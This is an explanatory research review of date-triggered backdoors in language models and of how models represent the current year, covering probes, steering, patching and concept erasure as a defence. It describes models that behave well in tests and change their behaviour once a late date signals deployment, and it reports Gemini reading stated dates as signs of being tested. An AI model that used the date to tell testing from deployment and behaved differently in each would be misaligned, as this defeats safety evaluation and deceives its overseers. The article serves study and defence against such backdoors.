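# Date triggers in language models, and what happens when a model's sense of the present is erased

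## What are a date trigger and a model's sense of the present?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the program gives high probability to the words that actually come next. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should answer. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues report a cutoff of September 2020 for the Pythia models, a family built for research, and December 2023 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

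A language model has no internal clock, and its weights stay fixed after training, while people may use it for months or years. Whatever it treats as the present therefore comes from a default learned in training and stored in the weights, or from the text in its context. A model's "sense of the present" is shorthand for the combined effect of the two on what it writes. A model may have more than one such sense. Van Adrichem and colleagues distinguish the associative current year, at which a model's verb tense changes from past to present or future, from the declarative current year, which the model gives when asked what year it is.

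A backdoor is a behaviour that a model is trained to show only when a particular cue is present. If the cue is the current date, whether stated outright or inferred from events, it is called a date trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called the conditional behaviour. For example, an assistant might give sound financial advice when the date looks like its training period but recommend one particular bank from some later year onwards, so anyone who tested it only with early dates would find nothing wrong.

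### Why the date is a natural cue

Many backdoors are triggered by an arbitrary word. For *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that search for triggers, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues trained a small model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the word "flower" appeared in the prompt. A trigger can also be a circumstance. Another of their models answered wrongly when a system log in the prompt indicated that an audit was under way. *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for backdoors in running models, lists deployment conditions among known triggers.

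Like an audit log, the date can help a model tell whether it is in training or in use. Everything a model sees in training comes from before the cutoff, and everyone who uses the finished model does so afterwards, so a model that can tell the two periods apart can judge its situation fairly well. A password trigger works only if someone types the password, but a date trigger can reach every copy of the model at once without anyone's help.

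The date comes up in arguments about models that might behave well only under supervision, because a late date is about the simplest evidence a model could have that it has moved from training to deployment. *Taken out of context* (2023) calls a model situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. It describes the danger that safety tests could fail without anyone noticing because the model recognises them as tests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable model with unwanted goals would act as its developers wish as long as it expected a penalty for doing otherwise, and would change its behaviour when it detected the shift from training to deployment.

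A date after the training cutoff doesn't reliably show that a model has been deployed. Training data includes plenty of text about later years, such as forecasts and science fiction. Developers also test models after the cutoff. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 with pretraining data that ran only through 2024, according to Storyboard18, so its tests of the finished model also took place after the cutoff. A trigger set for immediately after the cutoff would fire during such tests, but one set for a year or two later would not unless a tester put the later date in a prompt.

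### Stated dates and inferred dates

The prompt often gives the date. In Llama 3, for example, the date is in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's first message. When no date appears, a model can still infer that time has passed from other text in the prompt, such as a headline about an election that isn't in its training data or a mention of a product that didn't exist when that data ended.

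A trigger based on stated dates is much easier to find than one based on events, because a tester can quickly try every year of the next two decades but can't know what the news will be in 2035. To look for a trigger based on events, a tester has only past events and invented headlines, which a model may not process as it would real ones. Inferred dates are also a noisier cue, since a novel or a hoax can mention things the model has never heard of even when no time has passed.

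Both sorts of evidence have affected Gemini 3, a released model that nobody had given a date trigger. Storyboard18 reported that when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried the model a day before release, it insisted that the year was still 2024. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model treated that date as in the future and the user's accurate text as fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reproduces some of the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote before answering. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model took search results from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it took the stated date, 12 February 2026, as evidence that someone was testing it. It still nearly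 always reached a reasonable answer.

Gemini read a late date as a sign of a test or a story. If late dates go with deployment, a model might instead be expected to read one as a sign of real use. A model apparently has to learn to infer "I am in use" from "this is after my data ends", and the inference does not follow automatically from the gap between cutoff and use.

Those transcripts are anecdotes from a few users, but the interpretability team at Google DeepMind has measured the same habit with 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and has looked for its source. The team fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned, several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the answers. The date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when they came from the training data for Olmo 3, an open model from another developer.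 Gemini's answers to the small share of prompts that mention dates were enough to pass the habit on, yet removing those prompts and keeping the rest of Gemini's answers had almost no effect. So a model's reaction to a late date can come largely from the example answers used in fine-tuning, including answers with no obvious connection to dates.

### Models with a date trigger built in

Researchers who want to know exactly what the cue is and what should follow it build a model organism, a model deliberately given a fault so that they can study it, much as biologists breed flies with a known mutation. Gemini's confusion, which is not a backdoor, is poorly suited to this kind of study. The AI company Anthropic reports that models have been trained to switch behaviour based on the year stated in the prompt, and that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Graham and colleagues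 report models trained to switch behaviour when the prompt refers to events after a certain time.

How much such models prove depends on how they acquired the bad behaviour. The essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment* ranks them by realism. At the least realistic end, researchers train the behaviour in directly, which shows only that a model can behave that way. Models with a planted date trigger belong here. At the most realistic end, the behaviour appears even though the developers were actively trying to avoid it, which is evidence about how likely it is. *Three types of model organism* classes planted backdoors of this sort as "worst-case" organisms, which are meant to be as hard as possible for a safety technique to deal with.

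A planted date trigger is thus a stand-in for one that a model might develop unprompted. It does not show that any model does so. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own models, and adds that the backdoor training may itself have produced the strong internal signal it found in them. Something similar has arisen unprompted outside language models, though the trigger was evaluation rather than a date. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a 2001 experiment in which self-copying programs evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards.

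### What happens between the prompt and the answer

Whether removing the date would stop a date trigger from working depends on how information moves through the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Years often span several tokens. OLMo 2, an open research model, splits "2002" into "200" and "2". The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers.

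The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention module has made its contribution. Since each layer adds its output to what is already there, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything written so far. That makes it possible to ask which component wrote what. It also makes ablation possible, which means disabling one direction, attention head or feature and measuring what changes.

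The attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from each position it can see. The better the match, the more of that position's content (its value) the head adds to the stream at the querying position. In the prompt "It is 4 May 2031. How old is someone born on 1 January 2020?", the current year is near the beginning but the model produces its answer at the end, and only attention heads can carry the year there. The other module, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token becomes the next piece of text, and the process repeats.

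The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. Much research assumes that a concept such as the year varies along a direction $\phi$ in activation space. If so, $\phi^\top h$, the projection of the residual stream $h$ onto that direction, measures how strongly the concept is present. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to estimate the concept from such a projection. Steering means adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activations, which should push the model towards the concept or away from it.

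Barez and colleagues regard the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a representation is curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that finding one direction for a concept does not rule out other representations of it. Other researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing a request, but the network may also represent refusal elsewhere. Likewise, a model with a direction for the year may also represent the year elsewhere.

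### The causal hypothesis

A date trigger might work as follows. Text that states or implies a date produces a date representation, meaning whatever in the activations carries the year or the distinction between past and future. The date representation feeds into a trigger feature, which represents whether the model is about to produce the conditional behaviour and causes that behaviour. The model also uses the same date representation to answer ordinary questions, such as how old somebody is or whether a contract has expired.

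> text → date representation → trigger feature → conditional behaviour
>
> text → date representation → ordinary date-dependent answers

The trigger feature needs separate treatment because a conditional behaviour may depend on more than the date. The imaginary adviser above, for example, recommends its bank only when the year is late and the question is about money. The main reason for thinking that such a feature exists is Anthropic's work on defection probes, which are linear probes that flag prompts about to set off the conditional behaviour.

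The trigger feature is a function $T(D, Q)$ of the date representation $D$ and everything else in the prompt, $Q$. An ordinary answer is another function, $A(D, Q)$. Concept erasure means editing activations so that a given kind of probe can no longer read a concept from them. In the ideal case, erasing the date fixes $D$ at a constant $d_0$ whatever the prompt contains. $T$ then depends only on $Q$, so a late date can no longer activate the trigger. The first prediction is therefore that erasing the date removes the date-triggered behaviour. But $A$ also depends only on $Q$, so the model gives the person born in 2020 the same age in 2031 as in 2051. The second prediction is that erasing the date also damages ordinary date use.

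The first prediction is only that the behaviour stops depending on the date. The behaviour disappears if $d_0$ falls within what the model treats as its training period. Otherwise, it would stay on permanently, which is worse than the original fault.

The two predictions can fail separately. If an erasure ruins ordinary answers about dates but leaves the conditional behaviour unchanged, the trigger depends on the text through a route that bypasses the representation the eraser found. If the behaviour vanishes but ordinary answers survive, the trigger used a separate date representation, which would be the best outcome for a defender. If neither changes, the most likely explanation is that the erasure missed and the year can still be recovered from somewhere else.

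A date trigger may bypass the model's ordinary representation of the date, as work on a different cue suggests. Gaperon-8B's developers planted a harmless backdoor during its training that makes the model switch from English to French after a particular sequence of nine Latin tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that for any trigger, a network has to detect the cue, carry a signal through the intermediate layers and redirect the output at the end. In Gaperon-8B, linear probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers, even though the model was about to output French. The signal was travelling outside the representation that the model normally uses for language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the same family of models and argues nearly the opposite,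 that the backdoor runs through the model's normal language circuits. Neither paper is about dates. If date triggers take a detour like the one reported in Gaperon-8B, erasing the ordinary date representation would remove the model's sense of the present without disabling the trigger.

The ordinary branch of the hypothesis is easier to check than the triggered one because it needs no planted fault. Van Adrichem and colleagues test a small version of it, in which a year variable determines the tense of the next verb, such as "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after a future year. They use a method called patching. They run the model on two prompts that name different years, replace a small part of the residual stream activations in one run with those from the other, and check whether the verb changes tense to match the copied year.

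## How do language models represent years, the past and the future?

Researchers must find a date representation before they can erase it, and they usually do this with a linear probe. They have fitted probes for time to many models, mostly with good scores. But "time" refers to several different quantities in this work, and a good score for one is not evidence about the others.

The sentence "In 1998 she wrote a play about the first moon landing" involves three kinds of date information: the mentioned year, the event year and the position relative to the present. The mentioned year is 1998. The event year is 1969, which a model can only get from its weights because the number doesn't appear in the sentence. The position relative to the present is a relation between two dates. Here, 1998 is before the model's present, but that would change if the present did.

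A trigger based on stated dates needs only the mentioned year. A trigger based on inferred dates needs something like an event year, and one that responds to lateness itself needs the position relative to the present.

### Fitting a linear probe for time

The standard method goes back to Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They began with the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the titles of 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. These dates are event years, which a name such as "Cleopatra" doesn't state.

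They ran each name through a model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, after every layer. For a given layer, this yields a matrix $A$ with one row per name and one column per coordinate of the stream (4,096 in the smallest Llama 2 model, 8,192 in the largest). The dates form a vector $Y$. Ridge regression then finds the weights $W$ that best predict the dates from the activations:

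$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a regression with thousands of free weights can otherwise memorise its examples. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means fitting the regression to some of the training examples and testing how well it predicts the others. Projecting a new activation onto the fitted $\hat{W}$ gives a predicted date.

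The test uses names that played no part in the fitting. For songs, films and books, all the works of one creator went to the same side of the split, so that the probe couldn't date one Stephen King novel from another. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true date, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average date. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

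Gurnee and Tegmark did this for three Llama 2 models and six Pythia models. Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. To find out whether the dates really lie along a straight line, they also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, on the same activations. If the model stored dates in some more tangled form, the nonlinear probe should have won clearly. At 60% of the way through each Llama 2 model, the scores were:

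| Model | Probe | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 7B | nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| 13B | linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 13B | nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| 70B | linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| 70B | nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe performed barely better than the linear one and sometimes worse, probably because it overfit. This is good evidence that a linear probe can read event years, though testing one size of nonlinear probe does not rule out other forms of storage.

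The best model's probe has an $R^2$ of 0.746, so its typical error is about half the standard deviation of the dates. If the headlines are spread evenly over 2010 to 2020, that is about a year and a half, enough for the probe to date a headline from just before a cutoff to after it.

A probe could also predict dates well even if the model had no scale of time. If the model had only separate features for "the 1960s", "the 1970s" and so on, a probe could assign each feature its decade and add them up, and the ordering would exist only in the probe. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted their probes with whole centuries, decades or years missing from the training examples and tested them on the missing block. They measured the share of items whose predictions fell closer to the true date than the tested item's own prediction, so chance is 0.5 and lower is better. For the 70B model, holding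 out blocks raised this share only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for entertainment and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. These results fit a continuous scale, although Gurnee and Tegmark note that a hierarchy of features not aligned with decades could also produce them.

Two smaller findings are relevant to erasure. Recovering the order of events took far fewer dimensions than recovering their exact dates, so a rough sense of earlier and later is among the more prominent features of these activations. A probe on the full stop after a headline also did notably better than one on the headline's last word. Information about when something happened apparently collects at punctuation, so an edit confined to the tokens that name the event would miss some of it.

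### Years written in the text

A year mentioned in the text should be easier to represent than one the model has to recall. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) wrote dates from 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, in three formats (for example, 2023-07-03, 03/07/2023 and 03 July 2023). They averaged the activations for each year and followed the path from one year's average to the next.

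At the input of Qwen 3, an open model family from Alibaba, the path is irregular because the vectors there mostly reflect how the tokeniser splits the digits. The English, German and Chinese paths have begun to straighten by layer 14 and are nearly straight by layer 21, but the Hausa path stays bent. Near the output the languages separate again, presumably because the model is about to produce words in one of them.

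The team also fitted a linear probe for the date and compared its $R^2$ across models with how well each model answered questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. Models with a higher $R^2$ tended to answer more accurately in English (correlation 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The link was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34) and almost absent in Hausa (0.10). The year usually predicted accuracy better than the other parts of the date.

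With only 35 distinct years and thousands of coordinates, a regression can easily find a good fit, so the differences between languages are more informative here than any single $R^2$. Training data could also explain the correlations, since a model trained on more English text about dates would probably have both a neater year axis and better arithmetic, even if it didn't use the axis for arithmetic. The researchers call their analysis correlational.

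### What tokenisation does to a date

The tokeniser splits a date into pieces before the model's first layer runs. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 27 October 1606 written as 10271606. Llama 3's tokeniser splits this into "102", "716" and "06", so the first token contains the month and the first digit of the day, and the year begins partway through the second. Qwen's tokeniser makes each digit a separate token.

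They score the damage with a fragmentation ratio:

$$F = 0.10\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{split}} + 0.10\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{delimiter}} + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta$$

The first two terms penalize splitting a year, month or day and losing the separators between them. $N - N_b$ is the number of tokens beyond those in a clean split, and $\theta$ measures how much the tokens differ from the clean ones. A date cut exactly into year, month and day scores 0.

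Tokenisers often handle future dates worse. The ratio for OLMo's tokeniser is 0.07 for dates from 2010 to 2025 and 0.25 for later ones, and for GPT-4o's it is 0.22 and 0.30. The tokens of a future date might therefore be unusual before the model has computed anything about time, and a probe that separates past from future dates could be detecting those tokens. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Qwen's ratio also rises, from 0.49 to 0.58, even though its tokeniser isolates every digit and so treats 2031 just as it treats 2021. Part of the gap must come from other differences between the sets of dates, such as their formats.

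Models can reassemble dates that have been split into pieces. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao showed four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell whether the two were the same day. They recorded the first layer at which the probe reached 80% accuracy. For dates between 1600 and 2010, and for dates after 2025, this was layer 12 in the 0.5B model, 15 in the 1.5B, 8 in the 3B and 4 in the 7B. They conclude that larger models reassemble dates in earlier layers. But for dates from 2010 to 2025, the probe never reached 80% in the smallest model and did so only at layers 16, 21 and 17 in the others, with no clear trend.

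They attribute the delay to uneven splitting of the prefix "20", but that fits poorly with a tokeniser that splits every digit. A simpler explanation is that two random dates from the same fifteen years are harder to tell apart than two from four centuries, because they look much more alike. In either case, the probe measured whether two mentioned dates match, not which year they named or whether that year was in the past.

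The order of assembly is irregular too. Llama 3 splits the string 03122025 into "031", "220" and "25", and a causal analysis in *Date Fragments* suggests that these fragments become active from last to first, around layers 26 and 27. *Date Fragments* acknowledges that this method has not been validated. If it is roughly right, there is no single early token from which a model's idea of the year could be erased.

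### Distance from a reference year

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, come closer to the position relative to the present. They asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, from 0 to 1, for every pair of years between 1525 and 2524. That makes a million ratings per model. They then tested which formula for the distance between two years best predicted the ratings. One candidate was the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, and another was the number of characters one would have to change to turn one year into the other. The third measures each year from a reference year $R$:

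$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \big|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\big|$$

for two years on the same side of $R$. For years on opposite sides, the formula adds the logarithms instead of subtracting them. With $R = 2025$ and natural logarithms, 1925 and 1935 are 0.11 apart, while 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart. The same ten years count for more than six times as much near the reference, much as people distinguish recent years more finely than distant ones.

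This formula predicted the ratings best for most models. When the prompt called the same digits "numbers" instead of "years", the plain logarithmic formula usually fit best, so the pattern is specific to years.

Li and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind it. They gave ten open models the inputs "Year: 1-8-7-4" and "Number: 1-8-7-4", and so on for every year in the range, and kept the neurons that responded much more strongly to the year version. Typically between 0.67% and 1.71% of MLP neurons passed, most of them in the middle and late layers. In several larger models, the average response of the top thousand was lowest at one particular year and rose in both directions. They fitted

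$$\text{response}(x) = \alpha\log|2025 - x| + \beta$$

to past and future years separately. In layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, the best layer they found in that model, the fit for past years had an $R^2$ of 0.756.

The response to past years differed from the response to future ones. In the ratings, too, models treated future years as more alike than past years. The researchers found that future years are also close together in three embedding models, which turn text into vectors and were not part of the rating task. Their explanation is that text contains few distinct events for 2300 or 2400, so little distinguishes those years. This would produce a past-future asymmetry even in a model with no representation of the present.

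The researchers also chose the 2025 in these formulas, because they thought a freely fitted reference year would absorb unrelated properties of the numbers. When they estimated the reference from the ratings alone, they got 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Over a range of a thousand years, moving the reference from 2025 to 2010 changes the curve very little except near the reference. The results support a special region around the early twenty-first century, but they can't locate a model's present to within a year or two, which a trigger set for just after the cutoff would require.

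### Steering a model into another era

If time has a direction in activation space, pushing activations along it should change what the model writes. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with historical periods in *Time Travel Engine*. For English, the periods were Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500), Early Modern (1500–1700) and Modern. They instructed a model to answer the same tasks as if writing in each period, then computed each period's steering vector as the average difference between its activations and those for the Modern answers. They also drew a smooth curve, which they call a chronological manifold, through the averages of the four periods so that they could steer to points between them. During generation, they added the chosen vector, scaled to 5 to 15% of the size of the activation.

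Moving along the curve changes the model's outputs. Qwen2.5-14B normally answers a question about how to live a good life in modern prose, but with the Early Modern vector it wrote "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". The content changed as well as the spelling. An and colleagues asked for lists of things such as philosophers and inventions, and counted how many items came from after the target period. In this base model (one without instruction training), 26% did with vectors taken from the curve, compared with 34% with the simple difference vectors.

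The curve lost its advantage in models trained to follow instructions. With the simple vectors, 19% of the items listed by Llama 3.1 8B came from after the target period, compared with 42% with a curve fitted to that model by the method that had worked best in the base model. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 26% and 45%. Results varied across test items by about as much as the averages themselves. Style and knowledge were also hard to separate. Removing the main directions for archaic style from the vector made anachronisms more common for the Old period, though not for the later ones.

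So activations that differ between eras affect what a model writes, but An and colleagues steered the period a text seems to come from. None of their tests moved a model from 2019 to 2031, and their Modern era is a single period from 1700 to the present.

A model's representation of years can be curved and still contain the straight direction that Gurnee and Tegmark found, because a curve can advance steadily in one dimension while bending in others. Erasing only that one dimension might still leave the year recoverable from the others.

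### Before or after the present

Training a classifier to separate years before the cutoff, labeled "past", from later years, labeled "future", would show little about whether a model represents a year's position relative to the present. The classifier would probably work, but it could do so even if the model had no concept of the future. If the model represents the mentioned year along a line, the classifier only needs to place a threshold at the cutoff.

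A better test would keep the mentioned year fixed and change the present date. In "Today is 4 May 2019. The lease ends in 2025", the end of the lease is in the future, while in "Today is 4 May 2031. The lease ends in 2025", it is in the past. A probe that classifies both correctly, on dates it wasn't trained on, must be using the relation between the present date and the lease year. None of the probe experiments described above varies the present date.

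The most direct measurement uses a model's outputs. Van Adrichem and colleagues give a model the words "In 1960 there", replacing 1960 with one year after another, and compare the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the past forms are less likely than the others is the model's associative current year. The researchers count present and future forms together because "In 2025 there is" may go on to describe an election that hasn't happened yet. Across 13 models, these five words accounted for over 90% of the next-word probability on average, so the test covers most of what the models would write next.

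This measures a year against the model's own default present, since the researchers supply no reference year. It is also a test of grammar, so a model could choose the right tense for 2040 without treating 2040 as the future in any other task. Van Adrichem and colleagues then link the choice of tense to a one-dimensional year subspace in the activations.

### Readable and used

A good probe score shows that someone can work out the year from a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model does so. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits probes to models' internal states just before they begin to answer, and says that whether the model uses a direction found this way "is a separate question".

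A probe may be able to read a year from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that year. The probe may combine several simpler features that the model uses separately. The model may also prepare information that it never needs. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that many different questions could follow a name, so it helps to have many facts about that name ready. For example, the year of Cleopatra's death may be readable at her name in a sentence about snakes without affecting how the model completes the sentence. Asking explicitly for the date made little difference to their probes' scores.

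To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a small test of this kind. They searched Llama 2 7B for individual neurons aligned with their probe's direction and found one whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", held that neuron at a series of fixed values, and recorded the model's predictions for the next digit. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for the one song, one film and one book they tried. They compared this neuron with nine others from the same layer.

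They also set the neuron to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles about places and popular culture, and listed the ten passages where its predictions worsened most. Only two of the ten required the model to predict a digit of a year. Most of the others required the title of a song or album. Evidently, either the neuron helps with more than dates or the model uses the date to recall which album came out when. Other researchers have disabled attention heads that carry time-specific facts.

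These interventions concern event years and ordinary recall. Even if a probe could read the current year perfectly, a planted trigger might not depend on the direction the probe found. It could instead depend on another copy of the date, or on a cue as shallow as an unusual sequence of digit tokens.

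## Does a model have one notion of the current year?

A model may not store the current year in one place, so erasing it in one place may not remove the model's whole sense of the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured which year a model treats as current in two ways, through grammar and through direct questions. After fine-tuning, both estimates fall within a year of the end of the training data. But they come from different stages of training and seem to depend on different parts of the network, and no method the team tried changed both at once.

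### The year at which the tense changes

The grammatical measurement is the tense test with the words "In [year] there". Let $p_y(\text{past})$ be the combined probability of "was" and "were" when the year is $y$, and $p_y(\text{future})$ that of "is", "are" and "will". In these terms, the associative current year is

$$\text{ACY} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future})\,\}$$

The probabilities in this table are illustrative and don't come from any real model:

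| Year in the prompt | "was", "were" | "is", "are", "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 2021 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 2022 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 2023 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 2024 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

This imaginary model's associative current year is 2023. Its preference changes gradually, and the definition records only where the two columns cross.

Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the test to 13 base models, which have had no fine-tuning. The associative year matched the year of the training cutoff in four models, was one year off in seven and was two years off in two, for an average error of 0.85 years. An older method, which dates a model by the version of a changing text that it predicts best, had an average error of 2.71 years. When the prompt also named a month, the average error fell slightly, to 0.75 years, even though the estimate for OLMo2-7B, January 2029, was five years off.

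Eight of the nine misses were early. The three Llama models, for example, were trained on data up to December 2023 but change tense at 2022. This is probably because people write about a year in the past tense mostly after it ends, so a corpus contains relatively few past-tense sentences about its final years.

The team also checked that the result didn't depend on the particular words. Six other templates, scored with a much longer list of verbs, gave a similar change of tense. In another twelve templates, the verb came before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019", and the team compared the probability of the whole sentence in the past and present tense. The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the cutoff, then dropped sharply there. That supports a link to the training data, but it may reflect how often text mentions each year as much as it reflects tense.

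The best evidence that the associative year comes from pretraining is from OLMo 2, whose developers trained it first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, curated mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues built two simple counting models from samples of each collection. One counted the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by each verb, and the other counted sentences that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs anywhere. They then read off a current year from the counts in the same way as from the language models:

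| | Web text | Curated mix |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact-phrase counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

The associative year changed with the data but was otherwise stable, even after fine-tuning. The two collections differ in many ways besides their dates, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, a table of word counts gives nearly the same answer as the models, even though it has no concept of "now". A model could therefore choose the right tense by learning separately which verbs go with which years, without comparing a year with the present.

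### Events without a year

A trigger based on inferred dates would need the model to place events in time when the prompt names no year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2 with 29 phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", covering events from 2010 to 2028. The present and future tenses did not become more likely for events near and after the model's cutoff, as they should have if it recalled when each event took place. The past tense dominated throughout, even for events that lay in the future, and more so after fine-tuning, perhaps partly because "During the..." commonly opens stories about past events.

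The team also asked the models for the latest example of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host city of the Summer Olympics or the most recently inaugurated US president. Each answer implies a range of dates. Tokyo, for example, implies a date between the 2021 and 2024 Games. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff to 4% of the questions and an older answer to 81%. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%.

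These models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, change tense at about the right year when the year is written out, but they show no comparable sense of the present when they have to rely on events. Larger models may do better. Still, an associative current year measured from written years is poor evidence of how a model would react to an unfamiliar headline.

### The year a model gives when asked

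Van Adrichem and colleagues measure the declarative current year with ten prompts. Some are direct questions, and others are requests for a story that begins with the current year. Base models get unfinished sentences instead, such as "Today, the year is". The model always produces its most probable next token, and the researchers average the ten years and round the result.

Before fine-tuning, a model's average answer is not very informative. At the end of pretraining, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and OLMo2-7B's averaged 2016. Each model gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After fine-tuning, both models answered 2023 to every prompt that drew out a year, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning data. The probability they gave it rose to between 50 and 60%.

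Fine-tuning might have had this effect by teaching the model to answer questions, which let it express a year it had already absorbed, or by supplying the year. To test these explanations, the team fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again on altered data. In one version, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data. The resulting model still gave one consistent year, but the year was 2021 and the model's confidence was only 19%. In eight other versions, they kept the examples and shifted the four-digit numbers by a fixed amount, and the declarative year moved by almost exactly that amount. Training on answers of any kind makes the model settle on one year, and the years in those answers largely determine which one.

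### What changes the tense inside OLMo2-7B

To find out how the model gets from a year to a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues searched the residual stream for a single direction that carries the relevant property of the year. They patched one coordinate of the activations between runs on pairs of prompts such as "In 1850, there" and "In 3200, there". If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the candidate direction, the edited activation is

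$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(u^\top h_{\text{source}} - u^\top h_{\text{base}}\right)u$$

Everything perpendicular to $u$ stays as it was in the base run. The swap succeeds if the model uses the tense that matches the source year, so that 1850 gets "will" or "is". A method called distributed alignment search trains $u$ on thousands of such pairs to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. The team repeated the search at every token and layer.

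They found a direction that works at the last token of the year (the final digit in OLMo 2) from layer 4 to layer 22 of the model's 32 layers.

A direction trained to change the tense might succeed by exploiting something the model doesn't normally use, so the controls are important. A random direction scored 14%, exactly the share of pairs in which both years already called for the same tense. A copy of the network with random weights scored 0%, even though some pairs needed no change of tense. This suggests that the copy wasn't producing the verbs at all, which makes it a less informative control.

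Other controls kept the trained direction and changed the text. The team copied the coordinate from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is", in which the number isn't a date, and from phrases without a number, such as "In Amsterdam there". They also tried the original prompt in capital letters. These are the shares of swaps that gave the source's tense:

| Layer | Number in a sum | Phrase without a number | Year, in capitals |
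|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 18 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

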